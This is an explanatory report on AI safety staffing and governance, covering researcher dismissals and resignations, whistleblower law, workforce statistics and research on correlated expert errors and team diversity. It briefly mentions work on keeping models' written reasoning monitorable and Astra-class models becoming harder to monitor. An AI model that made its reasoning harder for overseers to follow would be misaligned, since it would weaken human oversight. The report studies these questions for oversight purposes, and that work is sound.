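Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning people can follow a model's written reasoning and notice when it plans something harmful. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He thinks OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. All three deny leaking concerns about Astra's monitorability to the news site The Information.

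These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. An employee can break a sensible rule about confidential information while doing careful safety work, and Wang doesn't dispute that she opened the email. OpenAI may be keeping the details private to be fair to the three or to avoid embarrassing itself. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the evidence.

The effect on their former colleagues doesn't depend much on who is right. Korbak and colleagues point out that if conduct that seemed normal one month leads to dismissal the next, nobody can be sure what is allowed. A cautious employee may then tell outside evaluators only what someone has explicitly approved. OpenAI also lost people with rare skills. Korbak, for example, had been investigating why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with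 METR, but it hadn't done so by November, when it named METR as one of its four embedded assessors.

### The resignations of Coxon and Robinson

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

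Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, but didn't call it fake. He said his colleagues saw the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also objected on grounds of legitimacy, arguing that private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to develop such systems.

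Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He stayed in his job and believes the company is trying its best, but says it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human.

Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. He thinks the problem is the company's culture more than any missing rule, because rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI looks for problems in models that people are already using and then improves its safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this method "guarantees periodic failures"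 and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable.

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra days earlier, so its tests do sometimes lead it to stop a model before release. But Robinson had seen 12 launches from the inside, and one cancellation is weak evidence against his view of the pattern.

### Who is left when the worried leave?

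Five days after Robinson's essay appeared, Yoshua Bengio asked the researchers he had trained to follow. Bengio is one of the founders of deep learning, the method behind today's AI. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he accepts that insiders have information and resources that the public lacks. But he argues that their safety work isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admits that he once dismissed warnings about AI because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He also has an interest in their leaving, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit AI developer that wants to recruit such people.

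If many people took his advice, opinion inside the companies would change even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose ten people on a safety team estimate the chance that a new model will cause serious harm. Five say 4 per cent, three say 20 per cent and two say 50 per cent. The team advises a delay if at least half its members put the risk above 10 per cent.

| Team | Average estimate | Members above 10% | Advice |
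|---|---|---|---|
| The original ten | 18% | 5 of 10 | Delay |
| After the two most worried leave | 10% | 3 of 8 | Release |
| After the company hires two people who say 4% | 8.8% | 3 of 10 | Release |

The advice changes even though nobody has learned anything new about the model. A chief executive who saw only the average might conclude that the safeguards were working.

The real effect may be smaller, because worry alone doesn't determine who leaves. Coxon and Hubinger both think the danger is very large but disagree about whether to keep working at Anthropic. People who stay may also have less influence than one would expect from their numbers. Bengio quotes Coxon telling Time that many colleagues had accepted the race as a fact and kept their heads down, trying to make their own work as safe as possible.

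### Reasons to stay and reasons to go

In *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander opposes "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA), the view that worried companies should stop and worried employees should resign whatever their rivals do. He would prefer a global pause. If that fails, he wants safety-minded companies to be far enough ahead of the others that they can spend their lead on safety research at the last moment. He also wants them to have the best possible alignment teams for that work, which resignations would weaken.

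In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that a pause probably won't happen and that somebody should prepare for that. But he expects, though he isn't sure, that reasonable forms of stopping and warning would help even without a pause. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the plan itself in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that the plan amounts to the same thing as openly seeking dominance, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys speed up to arrive first. Bengio makes a similar point about American AI companies, each of which claims that only it would use the technology morally.

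Leaving does inform the public. Coxon's announcement had 104 million views within a day, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026), and it prompted Hubinger to give his own estimate. It also led Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, to explain his departure sooner than he had planned. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. But each person can resign only once, and the tenth announcement will probably get much less attention than the first.

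The choice to stay or leave also depends on the researcher's job. Coxon's work made models more capable, so his departure removed no safety check and may have slowed Anthropic very slightly. When a safety tester leaves, the company may lose someone who would have found a dangerous flaw. Halberstadt warns that the replacement may be just as able but not care about catastrophic risks. Some people reply that safety testers also speed companies up, because a company can't sell a model until it behaves well enough. If so, a tester who stays makes each model safer but also helps the company release the next one sooner.

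Halberstadt suggests that people take these jobs but publicly state beforehand what would make them resign, and coordinate with colleagues if they can. A researcher might say that she will leave if her company releases a model that has failed a particular test. She would keep her influence until then, and if she resigned, the public would learn that the company had released such a model. The drawback is that her managers would know to keep her away from that test.

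### What protects people who object?

California's Senate Bill 53 protects some of these employees, namely those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or their own managers about a breach of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophe here is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

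These protections leave large gaps. The bill doesn't protect staff who report to journalists or outside evaluators, so it probably would not have covered Korbak's conversations with METR. Coxon, who trained models, may not have held a job the bill covers, and his warning about a race to superintelligence may have been too general to be protected.

The largest developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. They must give the person who made the report monthly updates and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This lets a concern reach the company's leaders even if a manager would rather not hear it, but the company can launch a model well before the quarter ends.

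The fear of losing money can silence people more effectively than the threat of dismissal. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and its documents allowed it to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, refused although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed the terms, OpenAI dropped them and told former staff it would not enforce them. Employees who resign still normally give up shares they haven't yet earned, which can be worth millions. Those whose shares trade on a stock exchange are in a better position than those who need the company's permission to sell.

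A researcher could not learn from any of this what she may say to an outside evaluator. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would also help the company, because it could then identify which rule a dismissed employee had broken.

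## Who works in AI research and AI safety?

Companies build nearly all of the best-known AI models, so most people who know how to build one learned it at a company. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, covers 95 notable models from 2025. Companies made 87 on their own, universities made one, and five were joint projects between the two. OpenAI had 19 models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11.

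The research group Epoch AI uses its judgement to pick "notable" models by hand, for example because they advanced the state of the art or because many papers cite them. Industry looks much less dominant on some other measures.

| Measure | Industry's share | Where the figure comes from | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 92% | Epoch AI's list | Models that Epoch AI overlooked or didn't rate as notable |
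| First jobs of new AI doctorates, 2024 | 63% | A survey of university departments in the US and Canada | Other countries, and departments that didn't reply |
| AI papers, 2024 | 11% | OpenAlex, a public database of research | Papers in languages other than English, and authors with no known employer |
| The 100 most-cited AI papers, 2024 | 6% | OpenAlex | Research that companies keep to themselves |

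Universities wrote 68 per cent of AI papers in 2024. Companies wrote 19 of the most-cited papers from 2022 but only six of those from 2024, although their share of notable models kept growing. The most likely explanation is that they now publish less of what they learn. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models.

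A professor can therefore be one of the most-cited AI researchers in the world without having seen how a company trains a frontier model. A board that wants an adviser who has seen this will mostly have to choose from the company's current and former staff and its rivals' former staff.

### How companies overtook universities

Companies built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, reports these figures and attributes the change to companies' advantages in computing power, data and skilled people. The 92 per cent for 2025 covers all notable models, not just the largest, so the lower figure doesn't mean that universities' share has grown.

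Industry's computing advantage over universities has probably grown. The world's AI computing capacity has more than tripled every year since 2022, and Stanford HAI puts Google's capital spending in 2025 at more than $150 billion. Much of that money pays for things other than training models, but almost no university could afford even one frontier training run.

Data may be the easiest of the three advantages to overcome. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, built OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which did about as well as Grok 4 on several tests although it was nearly 90 times smaller. Stanford HAI attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. Matching an existing model on some tests is easier than building the first model of its kind, but OLMo's result shows that a small organisation can still do useful work near the frontier.

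Companies also pay far more than universities, with salaries in the millions for the best frontier researchers. Ahmed and colleagues found that the share of new AI doctoral graduates going into industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to almost 70 per cent in 2020. According to Stanford HAI, the share peaked at 77 per cent in 2022, then fell to 65 per cent in 2024. The 2024 figure excludes graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or in other kinds of work. Including them gives the 63 per cent in the table.

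The number of new PhD graduates entering industry hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, rising from 280 to 288, while the number taking academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. Nine went into government. Stanford HAI treats the rise in academic jobs as evidence against a brain drain from universities.

It is too early to say that the drain to industry has stopped. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* has newer figures, though they cover all US computing doctorates, not just those in AI. Industry's share fell to 54.8 per cent in 2024 but rose back to 61.4 per cent in 2025, as academia's fell from 40.1 to 33.1 per cent. First academic jobs are also often temporary, so some of the 145 may join companies later.

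All these job figures come from one yearly survey of departments that award doctorates. Half of the departments replied in 2024 and 62 per cent in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*. Even the departments that replied often didn't know what their graduates went on to do, and the survey has no employment data for 578 of the 2,093 people who earned US doctorates in 2025.

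Changes in which departments respond can also look like changes in the job market. The association used to total the answers from whichever departments responded, so one large department could shift the totals by replying one year and not the next. It now follows a fixed group of 63 departments, which makes its recent trend more reliable than the longer series for AI. The US government separately surveys people with new doctorates, and more than 90 per cent of them respond, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025).

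### Subjects, countries and sex

Figures on AI researchers usually start from computer science, so they can leave out people who came to AI from other fields. The departments' survey, for example, would have missed Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, who decide on releases at Anthropic, because both have doctorates in physics.

The size of the field depends heavily on which subjects count. The job figures for 2024 cover 459 new AI doctorates. Stanford HAI also uses a much broader White House list of subjects related to AI software, which includes applied mathematics and computer programming. American universities awarded about 6,000 doctorates in those subjects in 2024.

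Counts of papers have a similar bias. The 258,000 AI papers in the Stanford figures for 2024 are all in computer science, and the most common topics are machine learning and computer vision. A law professor's article on who is liable when an AI system causes harm would probably not be counted. The figures are therefore good evidence about the supply of machine learning researchers, but they provide little evidence of how many lawyers, economists or virologists know enough about AI to advise a company.

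Stanford HAI reports 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, far more than in any other country in its data. India is next with 50,460, followed by Germany with 48,520. The data firm Zeki finds these people through their papers, datasets and models, so it may miss company researchers whose work stays secret. The data also leaves out China, which is a large gap because researchers there contributed to 41 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, compared with 46 for researchers in the US.

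Many researchers in America come from abroad. Students from other countries earned about half of the computer science doctorates in the 2025 survey. Among people with new American computing doctorates whose job location the Computing Research Association knew, 93 per cent took their first job in the US. But the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the US has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year. If that continues, American companies and the bodies that oversee them will have fewer people to choose from.

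Women make up about 28 per cent of AI authors and inventors in the US. Their share is below a third in all 21 countries that Zeki covers, and in almost all of them it has barely changed since 2010. Women earn nearly 60 per cent of American degrees overall, but they earned 31 per cent of American doctorates in the broad AI software group in 2024, and 24 per cent of the computer science doctorates in the 2025 survey of departments.

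The ten executives and chief scientists whose careers this report compared earlier are all men. Ten people drawn at random from America's AI authors and inventors would all be men only about 4 per cent of the time, so the shortage of women in the field probably doesn't fully explain this. The comparison is rough, though, because several of the ten rose through business rather than research.

Black Americans are an even smaller group. In 2025 they received 14 (2.6 per cent) of the 537 computer science doctorates awarded to US or Canadian residents whose race or ethnicity was known.

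### How many people work on AI safety?

Organisations that work on AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in September 2025, compared with an estimated 400 in 2022. About 620 of them, at 68 organisations, did technical research, such as testing models or studying how they work internally. The other 490 or so, at 45 organisations, worked on policy, governance and advocacy. Some of the growth may reflect a more complete count.

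The count is a careful amateur effort. Its compiler found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated most of the staff numbers from websites. It lists ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but a researcher there puts the technical staff at about 18. It lists 25 at a Cambridge centre, although perhaps only a quarter of that centre's work concerns the risks of advanced AI. It omits academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation, as well as several Chinese groups.

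The count is most uncertain for the frontier developers. It gives OpenAI only 25 people, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind 40 each. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) made a separate rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggesting that all the people making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, gives the figure as roughly 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 200 of them at OpenAI.

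Replacing the count's figures for these companies with Olson's would raise the total to nearly 1,400. The two estimates may be based on different definitions of "safety", and Mentat points out that the column doesn't define the term. For example, someone who stops a chatbot from giving bad medical advice might be counted in only one of them. A reasonable estimate is that between 1,100 and 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety at these organisations in early 2026.

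Many more people have published something on the subject. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) counts 20,690 people who wrote 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics. About 45 per cent of the papers were purely about safety, so the people who wrote those must still far outnumber the full-time staff. But the total counts a student who helped with one paper the same as someone who has worked on alignment for ten years.

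These numbers are hard to compare with the number of people who make AI more capable, because the definitions rarely match. Olson's 373 people were about 3.4 per cent of the four companies' staff of more than 11,000, but that total includes salespeople, recruiters and lawyers as well as researchers. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that openings in sales and related work were rising fast. A company that doubled its sales force would appear to care less about safety even if its research hadn't changed. Dividing 1,100 safety staff by Zeki's 220,520 American authors and inventors would be worse, because the first figure covers jobs worldwide and the second covers anyone in one country who has produced something in AI.

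*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by applying the same definitions to every paper. A language model classified 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety meant work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. It grew from 0.5 per cent of accepted papers (roughly 35) in 2020 to 6.4 per cent (about 1,300) in 2025.

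About one paper in 16 was on safety in 2025. The share of effort could be higher or lower, because conference papers leave out research that companies keep secret, and because each paper could have only one label. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might make it both safer and easier to sell. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* tries to measure the share at the companies, but its author warns that the link between this measure and what really matters is doubtful.

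### What safety employers can't find

Safety organisations have many talented applicants but too few people to supervise them. This was the main finding when MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced ones, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so even organisations with spare money may turn good people away. These organisations prefer applicants who can already choose their own problems and work independently.

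AI safety employers are cautious about hiring because a bad hire uses up scarce supervision. They give more weight to a recommendation from a safety researcher they trust than to degrees, interviews or even published papers. Ordinary academic references count for little because, as one complaint put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Relying on trusted recommendations makes sense for each employer, but it helps people who already know someone in the field and may narrow the range of views within it.

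Technical employers most wanted "research taste", the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing and how much work each deserves. They found it hard to teach. Frontier developers also need engineers who can build a safeguard into a working product without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. People can't learn this outside a frontier developer, so developers mostly fill these jobs from their own staff. Outside evaluators may therefore find it hard to recruit anyone who knows from experience which safeguards are practical.

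In policy work, the main gap was experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies existed or how rules get made. According to MATS, reading doesn't help much because the work depends on knowing how officials behave, when to raise an issue and how to work with people who disagree.

*Survey results*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also lists policy experience as hard to find. The 38 people surveyed, who run organisations working on advanced AI, also struggled to find good chiefs of staff, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understand AI. The survey is more encouraging to newcomers than the MATS interviews. It found that one to three years of policy experience is plenty, and that a short course can be enough preparation for people with other useful skills. The exception is technical research, which most of the MATS interviews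 covered.

Employers' preferences change quickly. In early 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues reported on 31 earlier interviews for MATS. Employers then wanted people who could run experiments fast, and few wanted people whose main strength was original ideas unless those people had a strong record. By late 2025, employers still wanted fast experimenters, but most technical organisations expected original thinkers to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments. MATS hasn't formally checked how well the 2024 findings held up.

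AI may also make the shortage of supervisors worse. Employers told MATS that senior engineers notice when AI has written bad code, whereas junior ones often accept it. The employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. Hiring fewer juniors would save supervisors' time at first, but it would leave fewer people to become supervisors in ten years.

Both samples are small and come largely from one network. MATS chose its interviewees from its own knowledge of the field, and spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical research. When 80,000 Hours asked how newcomers should prepare, MATS was among the programmes its respondents recommended. Both organisations also exist partly to steer people into these jobs, so a reported shortage supports their case for more funding and applicants.

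Their respondents described the staff they wanted to hire, not what a director or trustee needs to know. Neither summary mentions a shortage of statisticians, or of people who have managed risk in aviation or medicine, although deciding whether to release a model draws on their skills. Safety organisations may find such people easily, or may not have thought to look for them.

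## Does the make-up of the field change what is built and how safe it is?

Safety organisations hire largely on recommendations from people they already trust, and most people who can train a frontier model learned how at one of a few companies. People with so much in common may all be excellent and still make the same mistakes, because they share training, data or assumptions. These correlated errors are the best-understood way the make-up of a field could affect its decisions.

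### What is a tenth similar expert worth?

Suppose ten experts each estimate how much harm a new model will do. They are right on average, but each of them misses by some amount. The variance, written s², is the average squared size of a miss. The correlation, r, measures how far two experts' misses go together. It is 0 if one expert's mistake gives no clue to another's, and 1 if they always make the same mistake. If n experts are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, the variance of their average estimate is:

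s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

This comes from adding up the errors. The variance of the sum contains n terms of s², one for each expert, and n(n − 1) terms of rs², two for each pair of experts. Averaging divides this variance by n².

If the correlation between experts' errors, r, is 0, averaging ten experts' estimates cuts the variance to a tenth of one expert's variance, s². If r is 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.55s², about what 1.8 independent experts would achieve.

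| Number of experts | Worth if r = 0 | Worth if r = 0.2 | Worth if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | Just under 2 |

Hiring more people of the same kind soon stops helping, because (1 − r)/n shrinks as the group grows but r doesn't. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out similar limits for any set of sources whose errors are related. Kaur's correction for safety tests that share a template is based on the same formula.

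The formula doesn't account for mistakes that everyone makes. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) divides evaluators' errors into random noise, biases that vary from person to person, and a bias they all share. Averaging removes the noise and some of the varying bias, but not the shared bias. If the whole field wrongly believes that a test detects deception, asking more of its members won't reveal the error.

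Panels of AI models that grade other models' work also make correlated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges labelled about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. A company that replaced a human reviewer with nine models might therefore gain much less than it expected.

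Adding one outsider can improve a group's judgment more than adding many insiders. If someone whose errors are unrelated to theirs joins the ten experts with a correlation of 0.5, a simple average of all eleven is as accurate as that of about 2.2 independent experts. No number of extra insiders would bring the group above 2. Even if the outsider's typical error is twice as large as an insider's, the eleven are equivalent to slightly more than 2.

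This only works if the outsider forms her own view and the group gives it some weight. A trustee who just repeats what the safety team tells her adds nothing. The outsider also has to be roughly right on average, which someone who knows nothing about AI may not be.

By this calculation, Anthropic's seven founders would be equivalent to about 3.2 independent judges when they vote if the correlation between their errors were 0.2, and about 1.75 if it were 0.5. Nobody outside the company knows which figure is closer. The founders could get some idea by writing down separate forecasts before they discuss a question and later checking whether their errors tended to be in the same direction.

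### When disagreement makes a group more accurate

Another mathematical result seems to support mixed groups even more strongly. When people average their estimates, the group's squared error always equals the average of their individual squared errors minus the spread of the estimates around the group's average. In the examples below, the true answer is 10.

| Estimates | Group average | Group's squared error | Average individual squared error | Spread |
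|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6, 8 | 6 | 16 | 18.67 | 2.67 |
| 4, 6, 20 | 10 | 0 | 50.67 | 50.67 |
| 4, 6, 0 | 3.33 | 44.44 | 50.67 | 6.22 |

In *Making the Difference* (2007), Scott Page, who studies complex systems at the University of Michigan, tested this on seven forecasts of which American football players professional teams would pick first in 2005. The forecasters' average squared error was 137.3 and the spread of their forecasts was 102.9, so the squared error of their combined forecast was the difference, 34.4. The best forecaster had an error of 75, so in this case the group beat all its members. Page concluded that diversity matters as much as individual ability, and called this a mathematical fact.

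The equation is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The newcomer who said 20 was much less accurate than the person he replaced, who said 8, but he made the group's estimate exactly right because his error happened to cancel the others'. The newcomer who said 0 was just as far from the truth and also increased the spread, but he made the group much less accurate. Nobody can tell in advance whether a poor judge's error will cancel the others' errors or add to them.

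Changing one person's estimate usually changes both accuracy and spread, so a manager can't adjust them separately. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example in which the spread more than triples and the group's squared error becomes over forty times larger. The spread can never exceed the average individual error, so a group with a very large spread must contain some people who are badly wrong.

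The equation does support the more modest claim that if two groups have equally accurate members, the group whose members disagree more will have the more accurate average estimate. A company should therefore look for people who are as good as its current staff but make different mistakes, which is harder than finding people who disagree.

The earlier example of a ten-person safety team shows how departures like those Bengio encouraged could affect a team's judgment. When the two most worried members left, the average estimate of the risk fell from 18 to 10 per cent, and the spread fell from 304 to 60, so the team became more uniform. If the true risk was 20 per cent, the team's squared error rose from 4 to 100. If it was 5 per cent, the squared error fell from 169 to 25. Whether losing the dissenters made the team's estimate worse therefore depends on the true risk, which nobody knew at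 the time.

### Does diversity trump ability?

Many tasks at an AI company require people to find a solution rather than estimate a number. Hong and Page (2004) made the best-known argument for mixed teams in such work in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, and summed it up as "diversity trumps ability".

Their evidence came mainly from a computer simulation. They arranged 2,000 possible solutions in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver was a simple program with three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checked the solutions that many places ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its steps led to one. In a group, the programs took turns, each starting where the previous one had stopped, until none of them could find a higher value.

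Hong and Page compared the ten programs that did best on their own with ten chosen at random. When the steps could be up to 12 places long, the group of best programs reached an average value of 92.6 and the random group reached 94.5. The best programs tended to use the same steps and got stuck in the same places. The random ones were slightly worse individually, but one of them could often continue where another had stopped.

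Romaniega illustrates the logic with a small example, adapted here to AI. Three engineers are trying to improve a safeguard that has four possible versions, A to D, with D the best. Anna can turn A into B and C into D, but can't improve B. Ben can only turn B into C, and Clara can only turn A into B. Working alone, Anna does better than Ben or Clara. But starting from A, two engineers with Anna's skills get stuck at B, while Anna and Ben together always reach D.

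Clara is as good as Ben on average, and she also differs from Anna. But Anna and Clara do no better together than Anna does alone, because neither can improve B. Ben is valuable because he can improve B, which is the one thing Anna can't do. Romaniega therefore thinks the result depends more on ability in the right place than on diversity.

Hong and Page also proved that a randomly drawn group of problem solvers will beat an equally large group of the best performers from a larger random draw, if the numbers are large enough and four assumptions hold. The assumptions are that no problem solver ever makes a solution worse, that none always finds the best solution, that any solution short of the best can be improved by someone in the population, and that one problem solver is better on average than every other.

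In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem is almost trivial. She first showed that it is false as stated, because problem solvers can move between two equally good solutions without making progress. Ruling out ties fixes this, but the theorem then adds little to its assumptions.

Thompson explained why with a die. Suppose each face stands for one of six problem solvers, who can be copied without limit, and each roll produces a copy of one of them. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce at least one copy of each, and the six together can always find the best solution. If we instead roll 10,000 times and pick the best fifty solvers, we will almost certainly get fifty copies of the single best one, who by assumption sometimes fails, so the random group does better.

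Page had used the theorem to argue that employers choosing two hundred people from thousands of applicants should look for differences among them. Thompson replied that the theorem doesn't apply to such a choice, because applicants don't come in identical copies. Ten painters would divide up the work of painting a house, whereas ten copies of an algorithm would all paint the same wall. She seems to be right on this point, since ten excellent machine learning researchers will overlap a great deal, but much less than ten copies of the best one would.

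Her criticism of the simulation has held up less well. She built groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure and found that they did worse than a typical random group. She concluded that randomness, not diversity, explained the original result. But that measure counts two programs as completely different if they use the same three steps in a different order. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) built groups that covered as many different steps as possible, without randomness, and these clearly beat the random groups.

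*Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* also defends the diversity explanation. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but calls her discussion of randomness valuable.

Grim and colleagues found a different weakness when they reproduced the simulation. The random group won in 97.6 per cent of runs, but the values were completely random, so a program that did well on one problem was no better than the others on the next. Its success was mostly luck, whereas people normally expect an expert to do well on new problems of the same kind.

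The researchers then made neighbouring solutions more alike, so that a good method for one problem also worked on similar ones. Once the solutions were similar enough, the groups of top performers narrowly beat the random groups, scoring 0.760 against 0.756 at one setting. When the researchers allowed a much wider range of step sizes, the random groups did better again. The top performers also had the advantage when groups were smaller. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another attempt to reproduce the original work, concluded that such models can't reliably show when diversity beats ability.

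Experiments with people are a better guide. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research as showing that diversity tends to matter more when a group is estimating a quantity, and ability more when it is solving a hard technical problem. If that holds for AI companies, a team investigating why a training run keeps failing should consist of the best engineers available. A panel estimating the chance of a serious cyberattack after a release would gain more from a mixture of security testers, statisticians and people who know how criminals work.

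Hong and Page meant differences in how people understand and tackle problems, not differences in sex, race or nationality in themselves. They thought people from different backgrounds often differ in this way, but warned that groups with varied backgrounds often have more conflict and less trust. The mathematics doesn't prove that the shortage of women in AI is unfair or that it deprives the field of useful ideas, though both may be true.

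### Do mixed teams write more about society?

Governments and research bodies often recommend that computer scientists work with philosophers, lawyers and social scientists. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) examined what such teams write about, using 101,919 AI papers posted on the public repository arXiv between 2014 and 2024.

The researchers worked out each author's field from the author's earlier publications. If at least 90 per cent of these were in computer science and engineering, the author counted as a computer scientist. The other two groups were natural sciences and medicine, and social sciences and humanities. Authors with a more mixed record received two labels. A team counted as computer science only if every author had that label alone.

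A program then looked for sentences about ethical values, such as fairness and safety, or about public issues, such as health and misinformation. The researchers had trained it on about 1,000 hand-labelled sentences. They also used a language model to identify each paper's main research question, so that they could see whether social concerns were central to the work or only came up in passing.

Teams with a social scientist or humanities scholar, but nobody from the natural sciences, wrote about society more often than teams of computer scientists did. On average, 20.9 per cent of their sentences were about society, compared with 7.8 per cent for the computer scientists. The main research question was about society in 35 per cent of their papers, compared with 8 per cent of the computer scientists' papers.

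The difference in sentences shrank from 13 percentage points to less than 6 when Markus and colleagues controlled for year, subfield, team size and paper length. More than half of the difference therefore seems to reflect the kind of paper these teams write. The social scientists may not have caused the rest either. A computer scientist who already wants to study hate speech has a good reason to invite a sociologist, and might have written about society without one.

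Teams of computer scientists produced 49 per cent of the sentences about society in 2014 and 71 per cent in 2024, while the share from teams with social scientists fell from 26 to 4 per cent. Markus and colleagues also say that the proportion of mixed teams stayed at about 75 per cent. This must be a mistake, because their chart shows that teams of computer scientists wrote most of the papers in every year.

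The trend could mean that computer scientists have learned to think about society for themselves. It could also come partly from how researchers are classified. Someone who studies the ethics of AI but publishes only at computer science conferences counts as a computer scientist, even if she has read a lot of philosophy. As AI ethics and computational social science have grown into specialties with their own technical papers, more of the people who work in them will have been counted this way.

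The study also measured attention to society in papers, which is very different from safety in products. It counted even a brief mention of a social topic, such as the use of political tweets as data. A paper on a new way to read medical scans could score highly even if nobody had checked whether the system was safe, while a paper on detecting errors in a model's internal calculations might score zero and still prevent an accident. The repository also leaves out much of the work that companies keep private, which is the most likely to shape a frontier model.

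The scores were also based on incomplete text. Markus and colleagues meant to use each paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion, but technical problems left 86 per cent of papers without an abstract and 35 per cent without a conclusion. The missing text probably affects the exact percentages more than the large gap between the teams.

### What researchers value, and what they study

Some conferences have tried to change what computer scientists pay attention to without changing who works in the field. NeurIPS and the Association for Computational Linguistics began asking authors for statements about the ethics or social effects of their work. According to earlier studies reviewed by Markus and colleagues, many authors skipped the statement or treated it as a formality, and those who wrote one tended to stress benefits over risks. Many computer scientists said they had too little training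 to know what to write.

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, examined the values expressed in 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences. Only 15 per cent explained how the project met a need in society, and 1 per cent discussed possible harm. The papers mostly justified the research by qualities such as performance, efficiency and novelty. They came out before ChatGPT and the growth in safety research that Silva measured, so a new sample would probably contain more discussion of harm.

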